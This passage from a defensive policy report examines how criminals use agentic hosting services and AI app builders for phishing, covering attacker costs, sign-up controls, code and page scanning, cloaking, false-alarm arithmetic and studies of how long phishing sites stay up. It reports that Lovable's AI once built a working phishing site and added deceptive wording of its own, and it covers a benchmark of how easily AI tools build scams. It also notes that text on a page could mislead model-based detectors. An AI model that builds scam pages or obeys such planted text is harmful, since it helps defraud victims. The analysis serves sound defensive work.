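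Liu and colleagues conclude that raising the minimum price everywhere would probably hold spammers back, while raising it in one place only moves them elsewhere. This problem is worse for hosts that serve agents, because an agent can switch hosts with one command. A criminal could also open permanent accounts through Stripe Projects before a host tightened its rules and use them afterwards. Unclaimed temporary accounts can't be stockpiled this way because they disappear after an hour.

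The timing of an identity check also matters. Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists, doubted that the first version of CNNIC's check would achieve much, because buyers had a week to correct suspect documents and most criminals need a domain for only a few days. CNNIC later moved the check to before activation. A phisher can avoid an identity check on a temporary Cloudflare account by never claiming it.

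### The attacker's break-even sum

A criminal breaks even on an address when the money from its victims equals what the address cost:

victims needed per address = cost of the address ÷ value of one victim

Suppose, for illustration, that one victim's details are worth ten dollars to the criminal. Halving that value would double the number of victims needed. The calculation excludes the cost of sending messages because it is much the same whichever address the criminal uses.

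Nosyk and colleagues found that nearly half of the malicious domains they studied cost two dollars or less. The roughly $10 that a scammer takes from one victim buys five domains at two dollars each, or 20 at 49 cents, the lowest price Interisle found.

An attacker who uses a platform subdomain on a temporary Cloudflare account pays only for the computing time to solve the proof of work. Assuming the sample challenge takes 20 seconds and a rented processor core costs five cents an hour, each account costs about 0.03 cents.

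| Address | Cost | Addresses that one ten-dollar victim pays for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| .com domain at the usual wholesale price | $10.26 | About 1 |
| Two-dollar domain | $2.00 | 5 |
| Cheapest domains Interisle found | $0.49 | 20 |
| Temporary account, sample proof of work | $0.0003 | 36,000 |
| Temporary account, hardest proof of work that Cloudflare's sample code accepts | $0.0011 | 9,000 |

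Even charging for domains doesn't deter large buyers. Interisle counted 85 million new domains under generic endings such as .com in 2025, and 8.5 million of them had appeared on blocklists by May 2026. It estimates that criminals bought 88 percent of the blocklisted domains in bulk. The largest batch was 10,848 domains under .bond, sold by one Japanese registrar in a little over five hours, or about 34 a minute. At that registrar's price of 75 cents each, the batch would have cost about $8,100. Creating the same number of temporary accounts would take about $3 of computing if no other limit applied.

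### Proof of work and rate limits

Proof of work is therefore a very weak deterrent to phishing. Cloudflare's June documentation described it as adding a short delay and needing no extra input, and this is equally true for a criminal's agent. Cloudflare could make the challenge harder, but its sample code rejects anything above 64 million hashes, four times the present number. To cost as much as a two-dollar domain, the challenge would have to occupy a processor core for 40 hours, and no honest agent could wait that long to test a page. Because the hashes are chained, a criminal cannot speed up one challenge with more processors, but can use a hundred processors to solve a hundred challenges at once. Proof of work is more useful against accidental floods, such as a faulty script that requests accounts in an endless loop.

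The rate limit on account creation could matter much more, because a criminal can't simply pay to exceed it. Its strength depends on the rate Cloudflare allows and how it recognises that two requests come from the same source, neither of which it publishes. If Cloudflare counts requests by network address, a criminal can spread them over many addresses. A very tight limit would also break Cloudflare's service for other platforms, since a site builder requests accounts for all its users from its own servers.

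A small operation needs few accounts. Keeping one phishing page online all day takes 24 accounts, one an hour, and a developer testing several projects might use as many. But the page's address changes every hour, so links the phisher has already sent stop working unless they go through a redirect on another host.

### Payment methods and spending limits

Requiring a card gives the host a way to connect accounts, but it doesn't keep out criminals who are willing to pay. Interisle infers that many do pay with real money, because if most used stolen cards, registrars would be losing money to reversed charges and would cancel far more domains during the short refund period. It calls for more study of how criminals pay. Nosyk and colleagues can't settle the question either, because nearly every registration in their data was at a registrar that accepted cards.

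Stripe Projects requires a payment method only before a user takes a paid plan, according to Stripe's *projects billing*. An agent that uses only free plans can open accounts and deploy without one.

The 100-dollar monthly limit, by contrast, protects the person who pays. Cloudflare announced it as an answer to users who worry that an agent will buy dozens of domains and leave them with the bill. Banna similarly describes the later limits for individual providers as a way to keep an agent from using up a budget. If the person who pays is the criminal, they can choose their own monthly limit, because Stripe lets the account holder raise it with one command.

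A $100 spending limit also doesn't restrict an agent that puts up pages on a free plan, since it spends nothing however many it creates. The limit does restrict purchases of paid domains, but only loosely. A hundred dollars buys 50 two-dollar domains or nine .com domains at the wholesale price, and because the limit applies to each provider separately, the agent can spend the same amount again at another domain seller. The limit is most useful when a thief takes over a Stripe account, since it caps the owner's loss until the thief raises the limit or the owner notices.

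### Identity attested by a third party

With Stripe Projects, the host relies on Stripe instead of checking the customer itself. E2B, which rents out isolated environments where agents run code, says that Stripe already knows the user and has a payment method, so it "can vouch for you". In its *Developer Terms for Stripe Projects*, Stripe (2026) says that it may give the provider the user's name, email address, Stripe account identifier and payment token. It also says that it may verify the user's identity, but the terms don't establish whether it has done so for any particular account.

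The host learns that someone is signed in to a certain Stripe account. If a criminal has stolen or bought that account, the name and email address may be accurate but belong to the theft victim, or to a person who sold the login and knows nothing about the phishing page. The attestation can then make matters worse, because an old account with a good payment history looks safer than the new one the criminal would otherwise have opened.

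Attestation still raises the criminal's costs, but how much depends on what happens after the first abuse report. Suppose a stolen account costs 50 dollars, again an assumed figure. If the criminal can use it for 50 phishing pages before anyone closes it, it adds one dollar to the cost of each page. If the first host to find a phishing page tells Stripe, and Stripe cuts the account off from every provider, that one page must recover the full 50 dollars, which takes five victims at ten dollars each. Stripe's terms allow it to suspend a user's access at any time and for any reason. The account identifier lets hosts refer consistently to the same customer, so it may be more useful to them than the name.

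Without that kind of follow-up, even a publicly known abuser may be able to keep registering domains. In May 2025 the US government sanctioned FUNNULL, a company that supplies infrastructure to investment scammers. Interisle found that FUNNULL then registered thousands more domains, including large sets at US registrars, which the sanctions barred from dealing with it.

### The cost to honest users and agents

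Every one of these controls also turns away some legitimate customers. Chatterjee and colleagues argue for temporary accounts because an agent working in the background has nobody to open a browser, copy a code or approve a prompt, so a sign-up step that merely annoys a developer stops the agent altogether. A criminal who opens thousands of accounts can write one program to get through the form, or pay someone to do it, and spread the effort or expense over all of them, which a student with one project and no card can't do.

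In the .cn case, the number of domains fell from 13 million to under 4 million, according to *Evolution of .cn Registrations* by CENTR, an association of European country registries. CENTR says the lost domains were mainly illicit but does not say how many belonged to honest owners. Individuals had trouble registering until CNNIC began to accept personal identity documents in place of company papers. Registrations have grown since 2011, which CENTR attributes partly to .cn's better reputation.

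Sellers weigh these losses against harm that falls mostly on other people. Interisle points out that a registrar may rationally tolerate criminal customers if deterring them costs more than serving them, or would drive away honest customers who bring in more profit. Its counterexample is the .xyz ending, which grew from 4.4 million to 8.7 million domains in 2025, while only 3.8 percent of its new registrations appeared on blocklists, compared with an average of 10 percent. Interisle could not explain how the registry managed this.

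For agentic hosting, limiting what an account can do may inconvenience honest users less than a sign-up check would. Cloudflare limits the size of files and databases on temporary accounts, but these limits affect large applications long before they affect a phishing page, which needs only one form and somewhere to store passwords. A cap on visitors would target phishing better. If an unclaimed page stopped loading after 20 different visitors, an agent could usually still test its work and its user could show the result to a few colleagues, but a phisher would need a new account for every 20 people who clicked. The limit on the rate of account creation would then also limit the number of potential victims. Honest users who wanted a larger audience could claim the page. Cloudflare's published limits for temporary accounts include no such cap.

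## Scanning applications and accounts for malicious use

Once an account is open, the platform can examine how the customer uses it. Depending on its role, the platform may have the instructions that produced an application, the source code, the page served to visitors, the destination of any data they enter, the traffic, and records linking accounts. An outside scanner gets only the finished page. Lovable both builds and hosts applications, so it has nearly all of this evidence. When a coding agent runs `wrangler deploy`, Cloudflare receives the finished code but not the user's instructions to the agent.

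### Requests to an AI builder

An AI app builder that checks requests can stop a phishing site before it is built. According to Proofpoint, Lovable introduced such checks in July 2025, along with a daily automated scan of published projects. Earlier that year, Proofpoint's researchers had met no resistance when they used Lovable to create a working phishing site, including server code, with one or two prompts. Lovable also added deceptive wording of its own.

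In August 2025, Lovable's head of security wrote that the company checks all content against more than a dozen of its own policies and blocks about 1,000 projects a day (Andriushchenko, 2025, *Lovable is where vibe coding meets security*). The post doesn't give the number of projects started each day or how many blocked projects were harmless, so readers can't tell how accurate the filter is.

Guardio, a browser security company, has tested Lovable from outside with its VibeScamming benchmark, which measures how easily someone can get an AI tool to build a scam. Lovable scored 1.8 out of 10, according to Momen, a competing app builder, and a low score means that the tool is easy to abuse. Guardio published its findings in April 2025, before Lovable added the July checks. But SC Media's *Illicit activity powered by Lovable website builder abuse on the rise* reports that Guardio created a malicious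 site after those checks were added, without any warning. One success shows that the filter has gaps, but not how large they are. The benchmark also doesn't count refusals of legitimate requests, so a builder that refused everything would presumably score very well. Guardio also has a commercial interest, since it now supplies Lovable with a scanner.

Requests are hard to judge because a phisher doesn't need to mention phishing. Ji and colleagues used prompts as plain as "generate a website that looks like Facebook.com", which a developer testing a password manager might also type. The models answered about 99 percent of requests made in words alone, and 93 to 96 percent of those that included a screenshot or the original page's code. Refusals also depended on the brand. GPT 5 refused 24 percent of requests to imitate Wells Fargo but only 12 percent for Facebook.

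Some parts of a phishing operation look harmless by themselves. The lovable.app page in the Tycoon campaign, for example, was a maths puzzle with a link behind it. A criminal can also avoid scanning altogether by generating the code with an uncensored model and uploading it to an ordinary host.

### Source code

Hosts can recognise copies of known phishing kits as soon as customers upload them by checking the code against stored fingerprints. This works because criminals copy kits heavily. Earlier research that Ji and colleagues review found that 90 percent of kits share at least 90 percent of their code with another kit, and that criminals put the same landing-page script on 47 domains on average.

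In *Classification of Web Phishing Kits for early detection by platform providers*, Venturi, Colajanni and colleagues (2022) tried to recognise phishing kits that nobody had fingerprinted. They searched the code of 2,245 kits from a public collection for evasion, which keeps scanners and search engines away from a page, and obfuscation, which makes code hard to read. They found evasion in 920 kits (41 percent) and obfuscation in 376 (17 percent). They then trained classifiers to predict which kits used either technique from indirect clues such as the number of files, the folders and the method of sending out stolen data.

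The best classifier, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees, caught 95.3 percent of evasive kits (its recall), and 98.2 percent of its alarms were correct (its precision). On obfuscated kits its recall was 93.0 percent, but its precision was only 78.7 percent. To simulate a new evasion technique, the researchers left one technique out of the training labels and tested the classifier on kits that used it. It still caught between 73 and 96 percent of them.

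A host can't use these results to predict how often it would wrongly flag legitimate customers, because every sample was a phishing kit and the classifier only separated evasive kits from other kits. Venturi and colleagues suggest that hosts could reject any code with evasion functions, but one of the signs they use is a robots.txt file that tells search engines to stay out, which many legitimate sites also have. The evasion methods they looked for are also typical of older sites that run PHP on Apache servers, whereas an agent deploying to Cloudflare typically writes JavaScript.

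The method also relied on a small group of kit authors reusing their own work. When a language model writes the page, the recurring patterns come from the model, so they also appear in pages that honest customers make with the same model.

### Matching pages that AI writes afresh

An exact fingerprint of a page fails if one character changes, and AI tools change much more than that. Hackread's *Hackers Exploit Vercel GenAI to Mass-Produce Convincing Phishing Sites* reports that v0 produces a slightly different page each time, so a criminal can quickly replace one that Vercel removes. Looser matching may still work, because AI-written pages resemble one another. Ji and colleagues grouped near-identical screenshots for each model and brand, and 73.0 percent of the generated pages fell into the largest group, compared with 20.3 percent for real phishing kits. Some of that similarity comes from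 the experiment, in which thousands of prompts asked for copies of the same four login pages.

The generated code also had recognisable traits. The pages were short, averaging between 199 and 811 tokens depending on the model, compared with 28,551 for the kits. Their forms usually set spacing, borders and shadows but left out typefaces and line heights, which large companies define for their whole website. Kits kept outdated styling instructions from the older pages their authors had cloned.

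Ji and colleagues propose the imbalance between layout and typography as a possible signal for detecting phishing, but they did not test a detector that uses it. They compared the generated pages with phishing kits and the brands' own login pages, not with legitimate sites built by the same models, so the imbalance may identify AI-written code in general. That would be of little use by itself on Vercel, where agents do most of the deploying. It could help when a page also claims to belong to a bank, because the bank's real page would not have this imbalance.

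Kit matching also remains useful because criminals still use kits. *A $25 template helped scammers build hundreds of phantom bank domains* (Markovic, 2026) describes a network of fake banks built from shared templates. Some sellers have added AI to their products. Examples include BlueKit, covered in *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (Malwarebytes, 2026), and Athena StealthRoute, a phishing service with an "AI Studio", covered in *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures and Mask Malicious Activity* (Maundrill, 2026). If such a service writes a new page for each customer but runs the same server code behind it, a host can match the server code. When users copy existing projects, as they could with "ups-flow-harvester", a builder can also record which project each copy came from and check all the copies when it removes the original.

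### The rendered page

A host can also open the page in a browser and compare it with the brands that phishers imitate. Phishpedia, a research tool from 2021, looks for a logo in a screenshot and checks it against a stored set. It flags the page if the logo belongs to a company whose domain doesn't match the page's address. Ji and colleagues ran Phishpedia on their generated pages and on the 64 real kits. They also used a Google image-recognition service to count the pages with a recognisable logo.

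| Source of the pages | Pages | Logo recognisable | Phishpedia raised an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 4.1 | 1,975 | 64.2% | 66.8% |
| Gemini | 2,051 | 43.0% | 47.7% |
| Llama 4 | 2,037 | 31.5% | 19.7% |
| GPT 5 | 1,682 | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| All 14 models | 28,121 | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| Real kits | 64 | 42.2% | 53.1% |

Ji and colleagues attribute the low detection rate to missing logos, and most of the figures support that, except those for Wells Fargo. Google's service found no Wells Fargo logo on any page, generated or real, yet Phishpedia caught 9 of the 19 Wells Fargo kits and 35 percent of GPT 4.1's copies. The logo counts for that brand are probably too low.

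Adding the right logo to a phishing page should make it more convincing, but it also makes the page easier to detect. A missing or broken logo was the third most common reason that participants gave for their similarity ratings. GPT 4.1 produced working pages most reliably, but its pages were also the easiest to detect. Llama 4 was nearly as reliable, and Phishpedia missed four-fifths of its pages.

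Ji and colleagues recommend looking for the brand's name beside a login or payment form, since most generated pages included the name. This would catch more phishing, but it would also flag honest shops that accept PayPal. Their test contained only phishing pages, so it can't show how many honest shops would be flagged.

Newer detectors use language models to interpret the page. *MemoPhishAgent* (2026), for example, is an agent that works from text and images and keeps a memory of earlier cases. These detectors don't need to find a logo, but phishers could try to mislead them with text on the page meant for the model.

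*How Cloudflare is using automation to tackle phishing head on* (Cloudflare, 2025) describes a system the company uses to assess reports of phishing. When someone reports a web address, a scanner opens it and records the page, its network requests and other attributes. Machine learning classifiers assess the page, while other tools look up its addresses in lists of known threats. Rules then combine the results and recommend a decision. Cloudflare based these rules on how its investigators had handled similar reports, and staff still examine inconclusive cases. The system probably works best on kinds of phishing that the investigators already knew, and it may repeat their mistakes.

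### Cloaking

Scanning a page is useful only if the scanner receives what a victim would receive. Phishers often prevent this by cloaking, which shows harmless content to scanners and the harmful page only to intended victims. The kits that Venturi and colleagues studied cloaked pages on the server, by refusing or redirecting unwanted visitors. The fake captchas that Trend Micro counted have a similar effect. Cloudflare's *Vercel-hosted RMM abuse campaign evolves with Telegram C2 for victim filtering* describes criminals who used Telegram to filter their victims.

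The host is in a better position than an outside scanner because it has the code that decides who gets which page. It also delivers the page to real visitors, so it can compare their version with the one its scanner received. A difference doesn't prove fraud, since honest sites also vary their pages by country or block automated visitors.

If the phishing form is on another company's server, the host's own server holds only a puzzle and a redirect. The host can follow the redirect, but the other server may use cloaking too. Scanning once isn't enough, because a page can load its content from elsewhere and change after the scan.

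### Where the data goes, and who visits

A phishing page has to send what victims type to the criminal, so the destination of that data is a useful clue. The fake UPS site on Lovable sent it to Telegram. Cofense explains that Vercel's Telegram integration makes this easy, because a bot can notify the criminal whenever someone enters a password. An honest developer might use Telegram to receive messages from a contact form, but has little reason to send card numbers there.

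When an AI tool rewrites a malicious page, the place where the page sends stolen data may stay the same. A criminal who publishes 50 different-looking pages would probably prefer to collect the data in one place, and a host that finds the same Telegram bot in all 50 can remove them together. An outside scanner often can't see which bot a page uses, because the bot's details are in server code that visitors never receive.

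Some malicious pages store stolen passwords instead of sending them elsewhere. On a temporary Cloudflare account, the passwords can stay in the account's own database until the criminal's agent collects them with its API token. To the host, this looks like an ordinary sign-up form.

Traffic is weaker evidence than the other kinds, and it arrives later. A new phishing page may suddenly get hundreds of visitors from links in emails, most of whom leave after submitting one form, but a newsletter sign-up page can produce the same pattern. By the time the pattern is clear, some victims have already entered their passwords, and a page on a temporary account may be close to expiring anyway.

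### Links between accounts

If a host can connect a malicious application to the same person's other accounts, through evidence such as a payment card, a network address, shared code or a shared destination for stolen data, it can close them all at once. Cloudflare does this on a large scale for copyright infringement. According to its transparency reports, it investigated "indicators for the accounts" behind infringing content in the first half of 2025 and cut off 21,218 related accounts from its R2 storage service. In the second half, it cut off 59,843, all by automated means. Cloudflare doesn't explain what the indicators are, how often they were wrong, or whether it uses the same method against phishing.

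These links are weaker when the customers are agents. A temporary account has no card to match, and its network address may belong to a site builder or to a cloud service where thousands of agents run. Shared code is also unreliable evidence of a link, because honest developers start from the same templates and use the same models. With Stripe Projects, the host can at least match the Stripe account identifier.

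### What the platforms disclose

Cloudflare publishes the most detailed figures. They cover phishing on content that Cloudflare hosts itself.

| Period | Reports received | Reports acted on | Acted on at Cloudflare's own initiative | Share of reports resolved automatically |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July to December 2024 | 170,390 | 51,859 | 194,002 | 78% |
| January to June 2025 | 131,405 | 40,596 | 82,498 | 62% |
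| July to December 2025 | 258,592 | 177,864 | 237,822 | 89% |

The number of actions Cloudflare took on its own initiative fell by more than half and then almost tripled. Repeated detections of one site don't explain these changes, because Cloudflare counts unique sites in that column. Cloudflare doesn't say in the reports whether the amount of phishing changed or its detection improved. As of July 2026, Cloudflare (2026) still listed these as its latest figures, so they predate temporary accounts.

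Vercel reports that it acted on 8,460 phishing cases, not counting a separate category for cryptocurrency. It found 3,851 of them itself (46 percent) and learned of the other 4,609 from outside sources. It suspended the service in 4,443 cases, restricted the account in 3,606 and limited the content's visibility in 411. Vercel doesn't state the period these figures cover, but the text refers to changes under way in 2024, before v0-built phishing received much attention. The figures include only cases that led to action, so they don't show how many suspected pages turned out to be harmless.

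Lovable uses both automated checks and people. Andriushchenko wrote that staff had removed more than 300 sites in two weeks, in addition to the projects the filter blocked. Guardio says its engine now scans every new site on Lovable and lets Lovable remove malicious ones before anyone visits. Guardio gives no detection or false alarm rates.

Neither Netlify nor Replit, which also lets people build and host applications with AI, appears to have published comparable figures. Replit describes a range of security tools, but they look for vulnerabilities in a customer's own project, such as unsafe packages. Lovable's Security Checker is similar. These tools protect honest customers from attackers, and a securely coded phishing site could pass them all.

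### False alarms at scale

Even a very accurate scanner can be wrong most of the time if malicious applications are rare. Suppose, as an illustration, that a host receives a million deployments a day, that 0.1 percent of them are malicious, and that its scanner catches 95 percent of those. Of the 1,000 malicious deployments, the scanner catches 950. If it also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the 999,000 honest deployments, that adds 9,990 false alarms, and only one alarm in twelve is correct. In general,

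precision = *p* × *r* ÷ (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

where *p* is the malicious share, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false alarm rate.

| False alarm rate | Malicious deployments caught | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90.5% |

A thousand malicious deployments a day is realistic for a very large host. In the second half of 2025, Cloudflare acted on about 1,300 hosted phishing sites a day on its own initiative. It doesn't publish its total number of deployments, so the malicious share is unknown.

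Research results need the same adjustment. The classifier from Venturi and colleagues had a precision of 98.2 percent when about 41 percent of the kits were evasive. That implies a false alarm rate of about 1.2 percent, if the test set had the same mix. With the same error rates and only one target in a thousand, its precision would be about 7 percent. Even if a scanner raised no false alarms, a test would need about 30,000 honest pages to show with 95 percent confidence that its false alarm rate is below 0.01 percent.

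Automatic suspension is therefore reasonable at the lowest false alarm rate in the table and very harmful at the highest, where 91 percent of the suspended customers would be honest. Automatic suspension is much safer for pages that someone has reported. Cloudflare acted on 69 percent of the phishing reports it received in the second half of 2025, and it says that some of the rest were duplicates of cases it had already handled. If 69 percent of reported pages are malicious, about 99.5 percent of the pages flagged by the scanner with the 1 percent false alarm rate would be malicious. Even if a host automates most of its responses to reports, it may not be able to suspend accounts as confidently after scanning every new deployment.

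A host can raise the share of malicious deployments among those it scans by scanning only the riskier ones. Suppose that 5 percent of deployments ask for a password or card number, and that all the malicious ones do. The host then scans 50,000 deployments, of which 1,000 are malicious, and a 1 percent false alarm rate produces 490 false alarms alongside 950 correct ones. Precision rises to 66 percent with the same scanner. But the host misses redirect pages like the ones on Lovable, which have no form. Requiring two different tests to agree also helps, but less than multiplying their error rates would suggest, because both would probably flag an honest developer's copy of a bank login.

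Delaying publication does less damage than suspension when the scanner is wrong. With the 1 percent false alarm rate, the host would hold back about 11,000 deployments a day, or 1.1 percent of the total, and the rest would go live as soon as the scan finished. Even a short wait has a commercial cost, though. Lovable replaced a pre-publication scan that took several minutes with a faster one so that customers wouldn't have to wait, and its deeper scans never block publishing. Lovable's scans look for insecure code, but customers would probably object to a slow check for phishing too. A host could let the agent open its new page immediately with its API token and keep the public out until the scan finishes. The agent could then test its work without delay, but the host would also have to scan each new version.

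At two minutes each, reviewing 10,940 alarms a day by hand would take 365 hours, or about 46 people working eight-hour shifts. With a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent, four or five people could do it. Reviews also need to be quick, because a page on a temporary account lasts only an hour. Lovable promises in its *Phishing/Fraud Report* to act on confirmed violations within 24 hours. In the second half of 2025, Cloudflare took a median of 154 hours to process hosted abuse reports of all kinds that it didn't automate, including the time it gives customers to respond. For temporary accounts, a host could hide a suspicious page first and review it only if someone asks for it back.

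An attacker can get past a scanner that catches 95 percent of malicious pages by submitting new versions until one is accepted. If each version had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, an agent would need 20 attempts on average, which would cost about 0.6 cents at 0.03 cents of computing per temporary account. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, since a scanner that recognises one version will probably recognise the next, and the rate limit on new accounts would also slow the agent down. The host can also keep the rejected versions and compare each new page with them to look for the one that got through.

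## How long malicious sites stay online

A malicious site that gets past a host's scanner stays up until someone takes it down, the criminal abandons it or it reaches an automatic time limit. Uptime is therefore the usual measure of how well hosts and registrars respond. Published uptimes range from 33 minutes to 118 days, largely because researchers and companies time different things.

### How researchers measure uptime

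Outsiders can rarely observe when a malicious site goes up or comes down. Only the host knows when it went live. Researchers usually learn of a site from a feed, after a scanner or a victim has found it. Most studies measure uptime from that listing, so they leave out any time the site was online before it.

A site's measured lifetime ends when a crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, can no longer load it. The host may have removed the site, the criminal may have withdrawn it, or the server may have failed temporarily. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes phishing sites that show a false suspension notice to visitors who fail their cloaking checks. A crawler that failed these checks would record the site as offline while victims were still entering passwords.

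A few malicious sites stay online for weeks, far longer than the rest, so the mean uptime can be much higher than the median. If five sites last 1, 2, 5, 10 and 282 hours, the median (the middle value) is 5 hours and the mean is 60. The median therefore better describes how long a typical site lasts.

A survival curve shows the whole range. For every time *t* it gives S(*t*), the share of sites still up, starting at 100 percent and falling. The median is the time at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and the mean is the area under it:

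mean uptime = ∫ S(*t*) d*t*, from *t* = 0 onwards

If the share of sites still online drops steeply and then levels off, most sites vanish quickly and a minority persist. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse Technical Report* (Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues, 2022) plots curves of this kind for addresses that spread malware. Four days after blocklisting, 32 percent of the addresses under .net were still up, compared with 47 percent under .br, Brazil's domain.

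Some sites are still up when a study ends, and nobody knows how long they will last. The standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts each site for as long as researchers could watch it:

S(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*ᵢ ÷ *n*ᵢ) over every time *i* up to *t*

Here *d*ᵢ is the number of sites that go down at time *i*, and *n*ᵢ is the number under observation just before. Suppose researchers follow ten sites and four go down on day one. On day two, observation ends for two sites that joined late and are still up. On day three, one of the remaining four goes down. The estimated share of sites still online after day three is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45 percent. Dropping the two late sites from the sample would give 37.5 percent, and counting them as removed would give 30 percent. Both shortcuts underestimate how long malicious sites stay online.

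### Phishing pages after discovery

Later work usually starts from measurements that Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton made in spring 2007. Phishing sites in their data stayed up for a mean of 62 hours and a median of 20. *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing* counts 1,695 ordinary sites separately from those used in "rock-phish" attacks, which imitated many banks at once and kept changing domains and network addresses. Defenders' daily removals of rock-phish domains and of addresses were only weakly correlated (0.14), which Moore takes as a sign that the defenders weren't coordinating.

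The uptimes followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. The mean of such a distribution equals the median times e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. A mean of 62 hours and a median of 20 hours give a σ of about 1.5, which implies that about 23 percent of sites stayed up longer than the mean and about 8 percent were still up after a week.

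Bayer and colleagues measured how long phishing sites stayed online in the second quarter of 2021. They checked each address when a blocklist added it, then after 5 minutes, 30 minutes, and 1, 6, 12, 24 and 48 hours, and then weekly, for 12 checks in all. Phishing sites under .com had a median uptime of 12 hours and a mean of about 52 hours. Because the checks were so few, the typical site could have gone down anywhere from 6 to 24 hours after listing.

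Uptimes at free addresses varied much more. Phishing sites under .tk, one of five domain endings that the company Freenom offered for free, stayed online for a median of one hour. Freenom treated people with free domains as users, not licence holders, so it could cancel a domain without notice. Among platform subdomains, the median was five minutes at ngrok and two days at Google's appspot.com. Bayer and colleagues suggest that ngrok may look for abuse itself or work with trusted reporters. But ngrok connects a public address to a program on the user's own machine, so some pages may have disappeared because the phisher closed the program.

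Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, checked sites far more often. Over five months, their crawler visited each of 286,237 phishing addresses every 30 minutes, starting when APWG listed it and stopping after three failed visits in a row. The median uptime was 5.5 hours and the mean was 54 hours. The gap between median and mean was widest for pages imitating parcel companies. Pages imitating DHL had a median uptime of 1.9 hours and a mean of 62 hours.

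The mean of 54 hours is doubtful. With one visit every half hour, that mean would require more than 100 visits per address, but Lee and colleagues report 2.74 million visits in all, or fewer than ten per address. They also report means of 55.9 hours for pages that Google's blocklist caught and 36.0 hours for pages it missed. The average of these two means, weighted by group size, is about 40 hours, not 54.

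The true mean could also be higher, because the crawler may have stopped following most sites after about a month. For eight of the ten most imitated brands, the longest uptime is between 30 and 34 days, and the true maximums would probably vary more. Lee and colleagues don't explain how they counted sites that were still up at the end.

In the same study, pages whose appearance changed more than 100 times had a median uptime of 17 days, compared with 1.9 hours for pages that changed once. The study concludes that frequent changes help a page evade removal. Much of this correlation comes from the method, though, because a crawler that checks a page every half hour can't record 100 changes on one that lasts less than 50 hours. An AI agent could rewrite a page every few minutes, but these figures don't show that doing so would keep it online.

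### Domains last longer than pages

A phishing page can disappear while its domain stays registered, so studies of domains report much longer times. In *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025) tracked 690,502 phishing domains from blocklists over 39 months, excluding platform subdomains. On average, a domain left its registry's zone file, the list of active domains under an ending such as .com, 11.5 days after it first appeared on a blocklist. The average was 23 days for domains that misspelled brand names.

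The 11.5 days is better read as the time until someone disabled the domain or let it lapse. Lim and colleagues describe the domains as accessible to victims throughout this time, but the zone file can't show that, because a domain stays in it even if the host deleted the page on the first day.

They also found that the median time from registration to detection was 16.3 days for domains registered by criminals and 86 days for compromised legitimate domains. Neither figure measures how long phishing went unnoticed, because a legitimate owner may have registered a domain years before it was compromised, and a phisher may keep a new domain in reserve, as the spammers who stockpiled .cn domains did.

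The sorting of domains into these two groups is also questionable. Lim and colleagues classed a domain as compromised if it met none of four criteria for malicious registration, such as containing a brand name or belonging to a bulk purchase. This put 36 percent of phishing domains under the cheap ending .top in the compromised group. Bayer and colleagues, using a different method, classed only about 2 percent of abused domains under newer endings as compromised. Phishers probably bought many of the "compromised" .top domains themselves, under names that met none of the criteria.

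Domains linked in scam text messages last even longer. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) covers messages that mobile phone users forwarded to 7726, a number for reporting spam. The 5,854 domains in them had a median lifetime of 118 days. On the survival curve, 83.3 percent were still active after 10 days and 65.8 percent after 100. That share would have to fall another 16 points in 18 days to match the median, so perhaps the researchers calculated the median without adjusting for domains that were still active.

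### What happens before detection

Oest and colleagues detected victims' visits to phishing pages through the logs of the company being imitated. Many phishing pages load images from that company or send victims to its real site afterwards, so its logs record the visits. The researchers worked with a large financial company, which Lee and colleagues identify as PayPal, and their data covers 404,628 phishing addresses from October 2018 to September 2019. The method could detect about 39 percent of the known phishing hostnames aimed at the company.

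The study counts a page as detected when it first appears in a phishing feed. On average, the first visit of any kind came 9 hours and 42 minutes before detection and was probably the phisher testing the page. The first victim came 8 hours and 44 minutes before detection and the last came 12 hours and 26 minutes after it, a span of about 21 hours. About 63 percent of the victims had visited by the time of detection.

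These averages come from one company in one year, and the researchers counted only visits within a week before or after a page was listed. Even so, the early hours matter, because the study found that most victims came before APWG listed the page. Lee and colleagues nevertheless cite this study to support their description of that period as minimal.

### Why the figures disagree

| Source | Subject | Clock starts | Clock stops | Mean | Median |
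| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moore | Phishing sites, 2007 | Discovery | Site unreachable | 62 hours | 20 hours |
| Bayer and colleagues | Phishing under .com, 2021 | Blocklisting | Site down at one of 12 checks | 52 hours | 12 hours |
| Lee and colleagues | Phishing addresses of all kinds | APWG listing | Three failed checks in a row | 54 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Oest and colleagues | Visits by victims | First victim | Last victim | 21 hours | – |
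| Lim and colleagues | Phishing domains | Blocklisting | Domain leaves the zone file | 11.5 days | – |
| Netcraft | Its own takedowns | Not stated | Initial disruption | – | 33 minutes |

The three studies of pages have similar mean lifetimes, between 52 and 62 hours, but their medians fall from 20 hours to 5.5. The studies used different feeds, brands and checking schedules, so they can't establish whether hosts have become faster at removing typical pages but no better with those that stay up longest.

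Measured uptimes depend heavily on which feed a study uses. According to CircleID's *$300 Million Annual Loss Due to Non-Cooperation in Fight Against Phishing* (2008), researchers found that phishing sites lasted about five days longer when the takedown company working for the imitated bank didn't know about them. Competing takedown companies had not been sharing their lists. A study using only one company's list would therefore find shorter uptimes than one that also included the sites that company had missed.

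The way researchers select domains can also lower the measured uptime. Nosyk and colleagues found a mean uptime of about an hour for phishing domains, and none lasted a full day. But their dataset included only domains suspended within a month, which excluded the most persistent ones.

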